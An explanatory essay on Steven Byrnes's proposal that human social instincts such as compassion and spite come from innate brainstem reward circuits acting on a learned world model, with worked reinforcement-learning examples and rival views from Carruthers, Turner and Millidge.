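# Human social instincts modelled as model-based reinforcement learning

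## Background: reward, learned models and the puzzle of social motives

Social instincts are the inborn reactions and drives behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. Neuroscience has no settled account of how the human brain produces them. For example, a woman phones an old friend and tells him in a level voice that she has lost her job. He winces and briefly feels bad, although nothing has touched his body, his income has not changed, and he can neither see her face nor hear her cry. Her news changed his understanding of her situation, and something in his brain made that change unpleasant.

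Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed the fullest version of one answer. He proposes that the brain learns a predictive model of the world, including other people, and that inborn circuits turn certain states of that model into reward. He takes his vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science with old ties to the study of animal behaviour.

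### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and shifts towards actions that earned high reward. For example, a child who touches a hot stove probably won't touch it again. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has a model of the world, which it consults before acting.

Prediction trains the model. If a child expects a ball to land with a thud and it bounces instead, she will expect the next ball to bounce, whether or not she cares about balls. Reward trains the value estimate, a running guess at how good or bad a thought, plan or situation will turn out to be. Planning uses both. When the child thinks of climbing the garden wall, her model predicts a fall, the fall has a low value, and the thought gives way to another. She acts on the option with the best estimate among those that come to mind.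 Byrnes describes the brain as doing model-based reinforcement learning only in this loose sense, and he grants that its algorithms would not meet many textbook definitions of the term.

The simplest rule for updating a value covers a single step, where one situation leads to one reward and nothing follows:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value, the agent's current estimate of the reward that the situation will bring, and r is the reward it actually receives, which can be positive or negative. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. Suppose V starts at 0, α is 0.1 and the situation always brings a reward of 1. The estimate rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after twenty rounds it reaches about 0.88. Each step is smaller than the last because the gap r − V, the reward-prediction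 error, keeps shrinking. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error, as Adam Marblestone recounts in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. This match helped establish reinforcement learning as a useful framework for studying the brain.

Most situations lead to others, so the full rule also takes later reward into account. In the experiments in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), simulated agents added a second term to r, which was the best value available in the next state multiplied by a discount factor. The discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later reward count for slightly less. When there is no next state, the second term drops out, leaving the one-step rule.

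The rule works with any r. An agent rewarded for losing at chess will become very good at losing. What an agent learns to do therefore depends on what produces the reward, and Singh and colleagues studied this question. They put a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, their stand-in for reproductive success, rose by one for every time step in which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each a different way of scoring the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let the animal learn for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

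The best reward function penalised thirst, although thirst did not itself reduce fitness. Every other reward function that beat the best of those ignoring thirst also penalised it. The penalty had to be small, with fitness peaking at 0.04 when rewards could range from −1 to 1, because animals that valued drinking too highly ate too little. Evolution could therefore build in a reward for something that helps an animal only indirectly, and the welfare of its companions is a plausible candidate. But the grid held only one animal, and the experimenters could search through every reward function they had allowed. The result means that an inborn social reward is possible in principle, but it is not evidence that the human brain contains one.

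### Reward, value, drive and desire

Singh and colleagues, and Byrnes in *Social drives 1* (2025), locate reward inside the animal. When a mouse eats cheese, the reward is a signal in its brain rather than the cheese itself. Eating cheese will probably produce this signal at various moments, provided the mouse is hungry. The value is what the mouse has learned to expect. A whiff of cheese from behind a board already seems promising to the mouse because similar whiffs came before meals.

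The reward comes from an innate drive, a genetically specified circuit that in this case rewards eating when the body is short of food. Such circuits respond to hormones and other bodily signals, and this one doesn't need to encode anything about cheese. The mouse learned to desire cheese because its concept of cheese was active just before the reward, which made the concept seem good in itself. A mouse that had never encountered cheese would have the same drive but no desire for cheese.

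Desires last only as long as they keep predicting reward. Byrnes remarks that someone who finds a favourite pastime wholly miserable one day might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. The update rule gives the same result. If the reward in the earlier example falls to zero, the estimate of 0.88 shrinks by a tenth each round, to about 0.11 after twenty rounds. Yet the man with the telephone may go on wishing his friend well for forty years. If wishes fade when nothing rewards them, something has to keep rewarding this one, and Byrnes looks for an innate drive that does so.

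In most AI research on reinforcement learning, reward depends on what happens in the environment. This doesn't fit the man's case, since neither the telephone nor the voice he hears is unpleasant. Byrnes holds that in human brains a thought alone can trigger reward. He gives the example of a person who realises, an hour after a puzzling remark, that it was a compliment, and feels pleased even though nobody else is in the room. Sympathy works the same way in his account, because believing that a friend is suffering is enough to trigger it, however far away she is.

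### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

*Two subsystems*, the third post in Byrnes's 2022 series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do the range of things that people can.) The cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum belong to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, which he estimates makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. These regions have learning algorithms and a general layout from the start, but their adjustable connections begin at random, and their outputs are useless to the infant until they have learned from experience.

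In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus and brainstem form the Steering Subsystem, where the genome has laid down specific rules, such as raising goosebumps in the cold, contracting certain muscles in a set order to vomit, and rewarding eating when food has been short. Some of these rules act directly on the body. Others steer the learning regions by sending them training signals, hence the name. On this view, the cortex runs broadly similar algorithms in squirrels and people, and squirrels bury nuts while people seek social status largely because their brainstems reward different things. Byrnes admits that this example is oversimplified.

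Each subsystem also has its own sensory processing. The visual cortex learns to recognise whatever patterns occur in the animal's surroundings. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, runs cruder, inborn detectors. In mice, an expanding dark patch in the upper field of view often means a bird, and an inborn circuit makes the mouse run away when a detector picks up such a patch. The genome could not have wired that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortical cells that will represent birds are not fixed in advance. The telephone call is a harder case of the same problem, because no inborn detector could pick out "she has lost her job", and the learned concepts that represent it carry no labels.

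Byrnes thinks the brain's learning and steering systems are equally ancient. His two-part division may recall the triune brain, a theory popular since the 1960s and 1970s in which a reptilian core acquired first a limbic system and then a neocortex, but he calls that theory rubbish. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes does not claim to have invented the two-part division, and names the neuroscience-minded engineers Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George among those who hold a similar view.

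Some parts of this picture are better established than others. The dopamine finding is standard, and Marblestone treats the superior colliculus as a separate and mostly innate visual system without further argument. The idea that the cortex is a fairly uniform learning machine, known as cortical uniformity, is popular. There is also good evidence that the hypothalamus shapes social behaviour, at least in mice. Marblestone cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits behind the unpleasant state that follows isolation and drives animals to seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech, which found a circuit that gates mating. The sharp line between the subsystems is Byrnes's framing, as is the claim that nine-tenths of the brain learns from scratch while the innate drives all sit in the remainder. He reports that a few neuroscientists agree with him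 about learning from scratch, a few disagree, and the great majority have never considered the idea.

Marblestone is sympathetic to Byrnes's view. He proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, and he finds Byrnes's synthesis remarkable. Some of the support he offers is fairly indirect. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the genome's detailed instructions were concentrated there. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and much else, and a count of cell types cannot show how many of them are involved in reward.

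Marblestone gives a more relevant example in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came nearer to the remembered song or further from it. The reward comes from comparing a sound with a memory, without any food or pain. It also depends on social context, because the same circuits suppress the error signals when the bird sings to a mate. This shows that a brain can compute reward from learned content, but it leaves open whether a human brain does so with another person's feelings. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

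### The hypothesis and its standing

Under this hypothesis, the Learning Subsystem builds a model of the world that includes other people and estimates of how they feel. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem detect when the model represents someone as feeling good or bad. If that person counts as a friend, the circuits produce positive reward for apparent pleasure and negative reward for apparent distress. Through reinforcement learning, the friend's welfare becomes a desire, and the brain plans ways to bring it about. The man on the telephone winces because his model now represents his friend as feeling worse, and an innate drive responds with negative reward. Byrnes thinks the same circuitry also produces spite and the wish for approval under other conditions.

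He says he has been stuck on the problem since he took up neuroscience in 2019. He cared about it because of AI. If someone builds an AGI on principles like the brain's, its designers will have to choose its reward function, and he wants to know how the human reward function leads people to care about each other. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of the 2022 series, gave examples meant only to point towards the right kind of algorithm. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, published in November 2024, presented his first full mechanism. It reuses some introductory text from an earlier post that he now labels wrong. By the end of 2024, in *My AGI safety research*, he was calling the reverse-engineering of social instincts his main research project.

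The third version of the sketch's 26-page preprint appeared on 27 May 2026. In two posts from November 2025, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, he connected the proposed circuit with everyday experience. He added the 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto to the first post's references a month later, so their work was probably a forerunner rather than his starting point. In 2026 he turned to artificial agents in a long post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He warned that its ideas were "in great need of more scrutiny".

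The hypothesis remains largely one man's work, and nobody has identified the groups of neurons that it requires. Byrnes says he is less confident in the later steps of his argument. In the 2024 sketch he calls the background, meaning the two subsystems and the problem of unlabelled concepts, "rock-solid in my mind". He is as sure of the inborn sensory detectors, including detectors for other people, and of learned predictors that extend inborn reactions to things merely thought of. He feels "pretty good" about two newer steps, in which involuntary attention shapes what those predictors learn and the brainstem thereby gets information about another person's feelings. He describes the specific circuits for compassion, spite and approval, the part that would explain the wince, as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". These ratings reflect only his own conviction, and his field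 has mostly not examined even the division of the brain that he is most sure of.

Testing the theory will be hard. One reader of *Social drives 1* raised a series of awkward cases, said Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went, and suggested experiments with facial muscles and audiences. Byrnes replied that he knew the danger of explaining things after the fact, but doubted that such experiments were worth running because he could explain either result equally easily. He said he almost never has two plausible hypotheses for an experiment to distinguish. He is candid about this, but it is a serious weakness, because neither result would support a theory that fits both. He has more hope for anatomy, and proposes finding the brainstem cells that detect a face, following their outputs, and studying each target in turn as a candidate for the signal that another person is present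 or in mind.

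## How an inborn reward can respond to a learned idea

Jun mentions to a friend that Xiu thinks he is cute, and the friend is delighted. Byrnes uses this small event in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* to bring out a difficulty about inborn rewards. The delight presumably depends on inborn circuits, but nobody comes into the world with an idea of Xiu, or of Jun, or of what "cute" means. The reasoning runs as follows:

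1. People learn their concepts of particular individuals and of what those individuals think.
2. These learned concepts sit in the brain without labels, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent which concept.
3. Some of the concepts reliably set off inborn reactions all the same.
4. Therefore some mechanism must connect the concepts to the reactions.

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Marblestone, in *Asterisk*, traces the name to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the abstract symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. Byrnes's problem is narrower. The friend's concept of Xiu may refer to her correctly, but the hypothalamus would receive it as one pattern of activity among many, with nothing to mark it as good news.

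In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics which implies that he is stupid. Saying that the genome wires the right neurons to the right circuit explains little, because those neurons came to represent Rita, politics and insinuation only during his lifetime. If the brain learns the connection, it needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the theory has to explain how the brain computes that signal. Byrnes admits that one could instead conclude that the problem has no solution and that the brain doesn't learn its concepts from scratch. He rejects this conclusion, but some philosophers and psychologists would accept at least part of it.

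### From spiders to thoughts of spiders

Byrnes develops his own answer with spiders, where the inborn reaction is easier to see. When something skitters across the floor, a detector in the brainstem picks up the movement and the person feels jittery. The detector responds to fairly simple patterns of blobs and motion, so it may react to a centipede but miss an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. Yet people also become nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though the detector has nothing to respond to.

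To explain this, Byrnes proposes a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to forecast one inborn reaction from activity in the cortex. Its input, which he calls the context, consists of many signals that carry the person's current thought. Its output is a running forecast of the reaction. Its training signal, the supervisor, depends on what the brainstem does. When the forecast differs from the outcome, the circuit adjusts so that a similar thought will produce a better forecast next time.

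Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a formula here, but the simplest circuit of this kind would need only two lines of arithmetic:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(s − y)xᵢ

Each x is 1 when a particular cortical signal is active and 0 when it is silent, and each w is the strength of that signal's connection to the predictor. The output is y, the supervisor is s, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the thought of a spider is the only active signal, its connection starts at 0, η is 0.1, and s is 1 whenever a real spider sets off the reaction. After ten encounters with real spiders, the connection is about 0.65. The rule has the same form as the one for updating values, but its target is an inborn reaction instead of a reward.

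The predictor needs no advance information about which cortical signal means "spider". It can start with connections to many signals, keep those that improve its forecasts and lose the rest. The genome can, however, fix the destination of the predictor's output in advance. The brainstem can then produce the reaction from the forecast alone, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". The words "there's a spider behind you" activate the learned concept, the predictor's output rises, and the listener shudders. The same training could teach the predictor that a thought no longer precedes the reaction, so the scheme does not guarantee that a learned reaction to other people would last.

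Marblestone describes an earlier proposal for this sort of bootstrapping, a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. In the model, an infant uses an inborn cue, one object setting another in motion, to identify likely hands. An inborn face detector draws the infant's attention to the eyes, and because people tend to look towards hands, the infant can work out where they are looking.

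Some anatomical evidence from non-human animals also supports this. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of a centre for associative learning, so a brain can evidently use many specialised training signals at once. Greg Jefferis's group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge has traced the connections between single neurons in a circuit where learned and innate responses converge. In humans, Byrnes would look for the predictors in small clusters of cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, but he hasn't tried to locate them more precisely.

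### Attention and the learning rate

A predictor that learned from everything would learn many false associations. Byrnes imagines someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past. If both thoughts are active whenever the reaction occurs, the rule above divides the credit between them. After ten spiders, each connection has a strength of about 0.45, so a daydream about Taylor Swift would produce nearly half of a full spider reaction. The error would mostly disappear over hundreds of spiders and hundreds of different daydreams, but an animal has to learn about venomous things from far fewer encounters.

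Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by controlling attention. When the detector fires, the eyes and head turn towards the spider, and involuntary attention forces the cortex to process what the eyes see. Someone imagining a dress can picture it while staring at a swamp because the parts of her visual cortex involved are more or less disconnected from the retina. Involuntary attention reconnects them, so her thoughts have to fit the incoming image, and a thought about the spider replaces the daydream just as the predictor is learning.

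The other control is the learning rate, η. In Byrnes's example, it drops to zero unless the person is attending to what she sees. The predictor still produces forecasts while she imagines or remembers things, but it doesn't update. Otherwise, each time she imagined a spider with no real one present, the connection could weaken a little.

One objection is that people seem to still see the room while they daydream. Byrnes replies that some visual areas may keep responding to input from the eyes while others represent the daydream. He adds that attention can also switch between the two within a fraction of a second, and that people are bad at noticing the gaps. For example, they often miss large changes in a scene while believing that they see all of it. This reply is fair, but it makes introspection a poor guide to whether his mechanism exists.

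Imprinting in geese shows what a change in learning rate might do. A gosling fixes on a conspicuous object between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and follows it from then on. In Byrnes's sketch, a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor during those hours, after which the learning rate drops permanently to zero. In nature the object is almost always the mother, but goslings without her have imprinted on boots and boxes, as one would expect if a crude detector trained the predictor. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about the algorithms and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether it is right. He suspects that acetylcholine is involved in how the brain controls attention and learning rates in general, but does not know the details.

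### A flag for other people

Byrnes applies the same scheme to people. He supposes that humans have inborn detectors for faces, gait, voices, touch and smell, which all switch on a common signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem. He calls this signal the conspecific flag, a conspecific being a member of one's own species. A short-term predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag, and can then switch it on by itself. A friend's voice on the telephone might activate a detector directly, whereas a letter from her would have to switch on the flag through the predictor.

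Byrnes is confident about the detectors because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young. That is good evidence for detectors of some sort, but it doesn't show that they feed one general flag. Mating and parenting could each rely on their own cues without any shared signal. His best guess is that the flag is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where many cell groups take part in social behaviour, though he claims no particular insight into the location.

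An earlier sketch by Byrnes, about small children who are afraid of strangers, shows how an inborn circuit might treat familiar and unfamiliar people differently without an inborn concept of either. At the first meeting, the detectors register an adult and the child is scared by default. The predictors learn from this, so at the next meeting the child expects to be frightened. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the fear subsides and the predictors learn to predict safety. At the third meeting, the inborn circuit follows that prediction and the child relaxes. Byrnes doesn't insist that human children work this way.

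Xiu's name activates a learned concept, the predictor responds, and the flag turns on even though she is not nearby. The flag shows only that some person is in mind, not who she is or what she thinks of the friend. His delight therefore also requires a way for the inborn circuits to register her feelings.

### What newborns respond to

The best human evidence for an inborn detector of other people comes from newborns. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed that infants are born with some information about the structure of a face, which they called CONSPEC, and that it guides where newborns look. A separate device, CONLERN, learns what members of the species look like, but does not influence where human infants look until they are two months old.

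Experiments from the same period supported the theory. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues measured how well babies followed face-like patterns with their eyes. Their first experiment replicated an earlier finding that newborns track such patterns preferentially. The second, in a different maternity hospital, found that both the arrangement of the features and some aspects of the features themselves affected tracking in the first hour of life. The third used another technique to follow the preference over the first five months and found that it declined during the second month. According to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, newborns looked at a face-like image nearly twice as long as at one with the same three elements rearranged. The figure cites a later study in which the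 babies were on average 53 minutes old.

It is less clear what the babies are responding to. One rival explanation, the linear systems model, predicts infants' preferences from general visual properties of a pattern, whether or not it resembles a face. Kleiner tested the model in 1987, and other researchers took her data as support for it. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990), in *On the Reasons for Newborns' Responses to Faces*, replied that the model had failed on one crucial comparison between patterns.

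A later rival explanation, the top-heavy hypothesis, has been harder to dismiss. It holds that babies prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half than in its lower half, perhaps because the part of the retina that covers the upper visual field is more sensitive. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* describes an experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they were faces. By three months this general preference has gone, and infants in the studies covered by *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* preferred only faces.

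Byrnes could accept this result, since he only needs a cue that normally picks out faces, even if it also picks out other things. A newborn's surroundings probably contain few top-heavy patterns that aren't faces. A learned preference would be a bigger problem for him. Nelson (2001) argued that babies learn it because they see faces more often than other objects, so faces shape the brain's wiring from the first minutes of life. But *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, cites reports of the preference a few minutes after birth and even in the womb. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show it too. Rapid learning can hardly explain their preference, although animal results are limited evidence about human babies.

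*The Evolution of Social Orienting*, which tested chicks and human newborns with the same images, points out that early face preferences are not specific to an animal's own species. This makes the detector look less specialised. If a face detector feeds the conspecific flag, other animals' faces should trigger the flag too, at least until learning refines the response.

The evidence on location looks promising for Byrnes's proposal. Newborns have an immature cortex, and *Fast Detector/First Responder* reviews evidence that a route through the superior colliculus, the brainstem structure with its own inborn vision, handles their response to faces. Byrnes is unsure whether the detector is in the superior colliculus itself and distrusts some of the methods in this literature. The decline in the second month doesn't necessarily mean that the detector shuts down. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows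 Newborns' Looking Preferences* considers two explanations for it: the maturing cortex may suppress the early mechanism, or new habits of attention may compete with the mechanism while it keeps working.

CONSPEC resembles the first half of Byrnes's scheme, because an inborn detector directs a learning system towards the right material. But these experiments measured only looking. A baby who turns towards three dark blobs may have a conspecific flag that later trains a predictor, or she may have only a reflex that keeps faces in view while she learns about them through ordinary learning.

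### The case for inborn social concepts

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, thinks babies start with much more than a face detector. In *Innateness in Mind*, he uses "innate" to mean unlearned, and infers that a piece of knowledge is innate when natural selection would have favoured it, it appears in people everywhere, and infants show it before they have had much chance to learn it.

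He applies this test to mentalising, the attribution of thoughts and feelings to others. In his view, one mentalising system matures without learning in the first few months of life. It contains a few basic concepts, perhaps SEE, INTEND, THINK and TELL, and simple rules, such as the rule that an agent who sees something also thinks it. These are enough for a primitive grasp of false belief. If someone sees a toy go into one box and it is moved to another while she is away, the infant's record of what she thinks doesn't change. The infant can therefore expect her to look in the first box without having a concept of falsehood.

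Until 2005, researchers generally agreed that children could not reason about false beliefs before about age four. Since then, dozens of studies that don't require spoken answers have found signs of this reasoning in children between six months and three years old, using measures such as looking times, spontaneous help and brain activity. Evidence for TELL appears earlier in life. Six-month-olds looked longer when a woman asked for something using a made-up word, "koba", and an observer then handed her the object she liked less. They did not look longer when she coughed instead of speaking. Even newborns respond differently to two people taking turns speaking than to one person repeating the same sounds.

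Carruthers makes a similar case for what he calls tribal psychology. Nine-month-olds expect speakers of the same language to be friendly to each other. Twelve-month-olds expect someone to withhold help from an outsider who has harmed a member of her group, but to help a group member who has harmed an outsider. Infants this young have probably had little chance to learn about rival groups, so Carruthers infers an inborn mechanism that sorts people by cues such as language, joint activity and clothing. Adults placed in groups at random soon favour their fellow members. In a 2017 study by Hackel and colleagues, those who gave more to their group showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a reward centre, when they learned that a member had received something good.

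If Carruthers is right, the claim that social concepts carry no labels is doubtful. A concept such as THINK that matured in a predictable place in the brain could serve as a label. The genome might then wire a reward to "this person thinks well of me", with experience determining who the person is. Carruthers doesn't propose that circuit, but he comes close when he suggests that recognising someone as a member of one's group may directly and innately make one value her.

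Carruthers acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence, however. He is confident that the specific results of the 2005 experiment that opened the field would not hold up, because he thinks it demanded too much of infants' memory. Researchers now agree that a common method, recording where infants look in anticipation, is unreliable. In 2025 a large study across several laboratories failed to replicate a well-known finding that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. Carruthers replies that many other experiments, using other methods, support the same conclusion, and some of them have been replicated. Even so, the failure of the field's best-known results is a reason to be less confident in the less tested ones.

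A twelve-month-old has also spent a year among people who talk to one another and help their friends, and may have learned from them. Carruthers concedes that it is extremely hard to distinguish knowledge that matures from knowledge that a child learns, and most of what he defends are learning systems with some built-in structure. The newborns' response to turn-taking is harder to explain by experience, but it is much simpler than a concept of what Xiu thinks.

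### Whether the genome can find a concept

Alex Turner starts from the opposite intuition in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner compares evolution with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained system will probably have a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training where in the network it will form or how the network will encode it, so nobody can write code in advance to read it out. Turner thinks the genome faces the same problem with the cortex. It can wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina, whose position is predictable, but it cannot build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about her family, suspects that someone is scamming her or believes that someone outranks her.

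Turner considers the reply that concepts might form in roughly the same relative places in everyone. Detectors for edges come early in the visual pathway, detectors for shapes come later, and the concept of a person might form at a reliable distance from both. But people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place would presumably miss their concept of a person. Since blind people also care about others, Turner concludes that either no such circuit exists or it is not an important cause of their caring. The argument shows that such a circuit isn't necessary for caring about others, but sighted people might still have one, and several routes might lead to the same result.

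Turner initially gave a less than 4 per cent chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about 8 per cent to the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. He later lowered his estimate to 3 per cent, partly because of arguments from the 1950s that seemingly innate behaviour, such as pecking in chicks, can develop from movements inside the egg.

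Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, provide independent support for a limit on what the genome can specify. They note that its information capacity is orders of magnitude too small to specify the connections of an arbitrary brain circuit. They also start from the fact that animals have extensive abilities at birth, so compact rules can evidently build a good deal. The shortage of information is therefore a stronger argument against the genome encoding a full wiring diagram of adult concepts than against it encoding a handful of inborn ones.

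*The heritability of human values* raises an objection from behaviour genetics, which finds genetic influence on individual differences in most psychological traits. One reply in the discussion of that critique is that learning from scratch is compatible with a built-in architecture and with inborn rewards that change as the body develops, as the sex drive does at puberty. Genes could therefore affect what people value by changing how strong a reward is or how a brain region learns, without specifying where any concept is stored.

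A commenter made a more direct challenge, arguing that evolution had solved the problem repeatedly through what he called "proxy matching". In his account, a simple inborn circuit only has to roughly match a learned concept during a critical period of development. It can then train a better detector, which replaces it. Turner replied that he was confused, and that the comment did not seem to show that the genome reliably locates learned concepts. The commenter answered that the method is only reasonably reliable, and only when the early environment is normal. A different reader appealed to rough proxies and animal research. Turner objected that imprinting relies on direct sensory cues, which the genome can already access. He asked what the proxy for "someone's cheating me" could possibly be, and found the candidates he could think of implausible.

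Another critic argued that evolution had built elaborate circuits for regulating the body long before the cortex existed, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the state of the body. Thoughts of danger would then be linked to the old fear circuits from the start. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that abstract concepts are linked to those circuits too. He did not get an answer in that exchange.

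Byrnes's scheme falls between the two camps. Like Turner, he thinks the genome cannot specify where a learned concept will be in the brain. But if his predictors work, an inborn circuit that first responds to a face or a voice can come to respond to the thought of a person, though with some errors. The critic who raised the body's old circuits said it was unclear whether this access should count as direct. The disagreement may be mostly about terminology for faces and spiders, but it is substantial for cheating or rank, where there is no obvious cue to start from and Byrnes needs to explain what trains the predictor.

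### Evidence that would separate the views

If cells in a predictable place responded to what another person thinks, in both young infants and adults blind from birth, the claim that such concepts have no labels would look much weaker. Turner and Byrnes would both expect the location of these cells to vary with experience, but Byrnes would also expect the flag itself to be in the same place in everyone.

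Byrnes's account also predicts that the cells behind the flag respond to faces and voices first, and to a name or a remembered person only after these have occurred together with a face or voice. If the cells responded to the concept before any such pairing, that would favour Carruthers. Researchers could test this in animals by silencing an inborn detector early in life while leaving the animal's ordinary experience of its companions intact. If the animal still reacted normally to learned signs of an absent companion, then either the predictor can learn from other signals or the reaction doesn't need it.

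Mistakes would also help distinguish a trained predictor from an inborn concept of another mind. A predictor should inherit the errors of whatever trained it, as the gosling does when it follows a boot, and those errors should vary with the early environment. An inborn concept should depend much less on which faces or voices were around.

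## Whether concern for others arises without a dedicated reward

A brain could notice other people reliably and still not care what happens to them. To explain why people care, Byrnes proposes an inborn circuit that produces reward when someone else seems to feel good or bad. Other researchers doubt that the brain needs one. They think an animal that learns only from its own pleasures and pains may come to care about others anyway, either because its learning doesn't fully distinguish their pleasures and pains from its own or because its upbringing rewards kindness.

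### Empathy as a by-product of learning

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy is a by-product of how mammals learn. The genome supplies only a few kinds of reward, but a person can have far too many thoughts to learn the reward of each from experience. The brain therefore has to estimate the value of an unfamiliar thought from its resemblance to familiar ones. Its model of the world also saves space by reusing concepts. Millidge estimates that unrelated concepts for one's own pain and other people's would take at least twice the storage and data. The thought of another person's burn therefore activates much of what one's own burn activated, and the brain judges it to be bad too.

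A model with three signals is enough to show the effect:

V = w₁·(pain) + w₂·(me) + w₃·(someone else)

Each signal is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Suppose a child's own pain brings a reward of −10. It activates "pain" and "me", and learning divides the −10 equally between their weights, so w₁ and w₂ both reach −5. Then she sees another child fall. This activates "pain" and "someone else", and because w₃ is still 0, the sight has a value of −5. She would therefore prefer to prevent the other child's pain, even though she has never received any reward for it.

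Millidge calls this proto-empathy and treats it as an error of generalisation. He thinks it accounts for the motive to help. He traces the flinch people feel when someone else gets hurt to a similar error in a different system, which is centred on the amygdala and learns to predict bodily reflexes.

If he is right, sympathy should increase with resemblance, and nearly all mammals should feel some. He points out that people sympathise more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with closely related species than with distant ones. Rats will give up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat. But an inborn social circuit could produce the same pattern, since natural selection would often favour helping relatives and companions.

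Millidge also cites magnetic recordings of brain activity in Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Their brains first responded with empathy to both sides, then less to the other side and more to their own. This order fits a general sympathy that learning later restrains. But any explanation must also account for why the early response remained after these adolescents had had many years to learn that a stranger's pain does not hurt them.

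### Why the by-product should fade

Byrnes thinks that ordinary learning would remove Millidge's effect. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares tofu with feta. They look alike and can both be picked up with a fork, but people who have tasted both don't like feta just because they like tofu. Their brains represent the two as different foods and learn a separate value for each. "I am eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed is eating tofu" also have something in common, but only the first comes with a taste and a full stomach, so the brain should easily learn separate values for them too.

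The reinforcement learning update rule, V ← V + α(r − V), shows how quickly an aversion to another person's pain would fade if it came only from experience of one's own. Suppose the value of seeing that pain, V, starts at −5 and the learning rate, α, is 0.1. If seeing the pain brings no reward (r = 0), each experience moves V a tenth of the way to 0. If an inborn circuit supplies a reward of −2 every time, V moves towards −2 instead.

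| Experiences | V if r = 0 | V if r = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| 5 | −2.95 | −3.77 |
| 10 | −1.74 | −3.05 |
| 20 | −0.61 | −2.36 |
| 40 | −0.07 | −2.04 |

The starting value soon stops mattering, because in the long run the reward determines how much a child minds. A child who began at 0, with no proto-empathy, would also approach −2 if the inborn circuit existed.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes this contrast as one between generalisation downstream and upstream of reward. In downstream generalisation, the value estimate extends from one situation to a similar one, but reward still occurs only in the original situation, so experience corrects the estimate. In upstream generalisation, the circuitry that produces reward also responds to the similar situation. Reward then occurs in both situations, so the value estimate needs no correction.

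In Byrnes's account, the short-term predictors generalise upstream for both spiders and people. Without these predictors, a person could see a big spider, close her eyes and soon learn to feel fine.

A pause in learning keeps these predictors from losing their reactions, as it does with imagined spiders. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes proposes that the predictor for other people updates only when the senses detect an actual person. Millidge could propose a similar pause for the value estimate. Byrnes allows for this, but says such a pause would be a specific evolved mechanism and its advocates should explain how it works.

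He grants that some spillover occurs. A baby who likes hugs might feel good the first few times she sees someone else hugged, before her brain learns that these hugs bring her no reward. He also accepts that the concepts of being hugged and of someone else being hugged still overlap after her brain has learned to value them differently, and he thinks evolved social mechanisms may use this overlap.

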